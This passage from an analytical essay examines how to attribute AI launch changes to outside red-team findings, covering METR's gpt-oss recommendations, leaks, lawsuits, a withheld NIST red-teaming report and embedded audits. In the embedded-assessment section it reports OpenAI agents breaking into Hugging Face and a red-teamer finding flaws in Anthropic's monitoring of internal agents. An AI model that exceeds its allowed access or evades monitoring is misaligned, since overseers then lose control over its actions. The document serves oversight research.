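- One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further gain.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA, a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, from the risk thresholds. OpenAI said that this would leave a major gap.
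- The last was to estimate how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI said that closed models already answered most of the harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

OpenAI gave no public reasons for declining the remaining eight, although METR says that OpenAI explained its decisions on METR's own recommendations privately.

METR made 17 recommendations and published its own count of what happened to them.

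| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

According to METR, OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as implemented. METR's count probably differs because of the recommendation to publish clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI listed this as implemented because it had clarified its criteria. METR counted it as only partly addressed because OpenAI mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds" but never disclosed them or explained how it had set them.

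The counts of urgent recommendations are also hard to reconcile. METR marked 6 of its 17 urgent. If OpenAI's 22 include all 17, the other reviewers added only 5, so at most 11 could be urgent, not the reported 12. Perhaps another reviewer repeated one of METR's less urgent recommendations and marked it urgent. Even a published list can therefore leave readers unsure how many recommendations a company adopted.

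The review mainly changed OpenAI's evidence about the model, and there is little sign that it changed the model itself. METR recommended only one mitigation, which it considered a low priority and listed as not implemented. The review was designed this way, since OpenAI had dropped mitigations from its scope after an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines.

Even the cause of a change to the tests is difficult to trace. METR recommended training the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA, and it treats OpenAI's new dataset of laboratory procedures with deliberate errors as the response. OpenAI's model card also lists more training data of this kind among the changes that followed the review. But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues give another reason for creating the dataset. In their first experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

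Both explanations can be true. METR had noticed that o3 beat experts on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI's researchers could see the same weakness in their own results. A reader would credit the reviewers with the dataset after reading only METR's post, but would credit OpenAI's staff after reading only the paper.

Comparing the drafts from before and after the review might settle the question, but OpenAI treats the earlier draft as confidential. METR had mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper when discussing the risk criteria, and OpenAI asked it to remove the reference. METR says this was the only material edit and that its conclusions stayed the same.

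The published accounts of the review don't link it to the delay. The timing would allow a link, because 14 business days from the Monday after Altman's announcement ended on 31 July, shortly before the release. But METR doesn't date the review, which may have started earlier as part of the original plan. OpenAI might have needed more time because of the recommendations, or it might have accepted more of them because it had already decided to wait.

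There is better evidence that OpenAI ran more safety tests during the delay. Its model card says it added the open models Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to its comparisons when they came out partway through the process. Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking in late July, after Altman announced the delay.

These comparisons also made gpt-oss look safer to release. SecureBio had found that the maliciously trained version generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model at the time. After the new models came out, OpenAI concluded that no open model consistently led. Waiting a few weeks had therefore strengthened the case for release, whether or not anyone changed gpt-oss.

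### Testers, leaks, lawsuits and hearings

Testers can correct a developer's account, as METR did on the risk criteria. But they have an incentive to believe their work mattered, and most want the developer to invite them back. OpenAI says it never ties payment to results, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not the desire for future access. Testers may also see too little of the process to judge their influence. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave any outside tester of o3 was between two and three weeks, so a team could have left before engineers acted on its report.

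Leaks are more useful than system cards for learning what a company had planned before a red-team finding. Anthropic's leaked draft about Claude Mythos was valuable because it described the intended launch before the company had prepared its public explanation. But people are more likely to leak a dispute over an ignored warning than a routine repair. System cards tend to have the opposite bias, favoring routine repairs over disputes, but combining the two sources doesn't produce a fair sample of red-team findings.

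Lawsuits can expose emails and schedules that a company would not publish. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They alleged that safety staff had asked for more time to red team GPT-4o and that Altman overruled them to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. A complaint contains one side's allegations, selected to support its case, and they are not findings until a court has tested them. If the parties settle first, the public may never see the documents that would confirm or refute the allegations.

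Witnesses at official hearings can face penalties for lying, but their truthful answers can still leave it unclear what caused a change to a launch. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and red teaming GPT-4 before its release. This showed that the company did the testing, but not whether any finding changed the launch. A senator could have learned more by asking when OpenAI had originally planned to release the model and which finding, if any, had changed that date.

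Government testing doesn't guarantee a public record either. Wired reported in 2025 that a US red-teaming exercise had found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, including ways to get past their safeguards. NIST organised the exercise in October 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and the systems tested included Meta's Llama. The organisers wrote a report, but the government didn't publish it. People involved told Wired that officials held it back, along with other AI documents, because they feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

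The 139 findings show that the testers were productive, but outsiders can't match them to any repair. If one of the companies fixed a flaw the following month, outsiders would need at least a description of the relevant finding to connect it to the fix. Some of the systems were already public, so many of the resulting fixes wouldn't have been launch changes anyway. Even those fixes can't be traced, because the descriptions were withheld, apparently more for political reasons than because the details were dangerous.

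### What reporting and audit rules would reveal

Rules that require outside testing mostly ensure that the testing takes place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites two examples. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with these requirements.

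The Illinois audit could catch a company that promised outside tests and never ran them. It is less likely to explain a late launch, because a company can comply with its published policy and still delay a model for a reason the policy doesn't cover. The EU Code is more likely to reveal the reason, because developers are supposed to tell the EU's AI Office how they decided to go ahead with a model, including whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision. The regulator could therefore learn how a finding changed a launch, but the public may not, because companies send the full report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

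Charnock and colleagues also recommend that developers publish a follow-up after each assessment, listing the recommendations they will adopt and how, with regular progress reports. OpenAI's list for gpt-oss is a partial example. Such a follow-up would show what changed after a recommendation, but the company might already have planned the change. For each recommendation, the developer could add whether staff had already logged the problem or scheduled a fix. This would take little extra space and help outsiders more than a higher count of adopted recommendations.

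Embedded assessments could reveal more because they give evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An outsider working only through a public interface could not have found them, and would have had trouble showing that they were new.

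In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They worked in a setting similar to an employee's but without full employee access, and they couldn't query the model involved or directly examine some of the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither assessment was designed to explain a launch decision.

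Amodei and Altman have since committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators, and Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. Continuous access would greatly improve attribution, because an evaluator who is already there when red teamers report a finding can see the launch schedule, known flaws and planned tests as they stood that day, instead of relying on what staff remember months later.

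Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how internal agents are monitored and restricted, and with model alignment. An evaluator could do this work well without taking part in launch decisions. To learn why a launch changed, evaluators would also need access to the release decision and permission to publish what they learned about it. Charnock and colleagues propose detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. These terms would make it harder for a company to hide an unflattering reason for a delay, while still letting it withhold a dangerous prompt.

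Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover how companies make safety decisions, with access to governance records and staff interviews. This is the proposal most likely to reveal why a launch changed, because an auditor could compare the minutes of the release meeting with the plan that existed before the red team reported. They define four levels of assurance and describe the lowest as the best of current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, would rely less on companies' own statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. Until then, a company that rewrote its minutes might still mislead an auditor, but the auditor would have a much better chance than the public of noticing that a fix was already scheduled.
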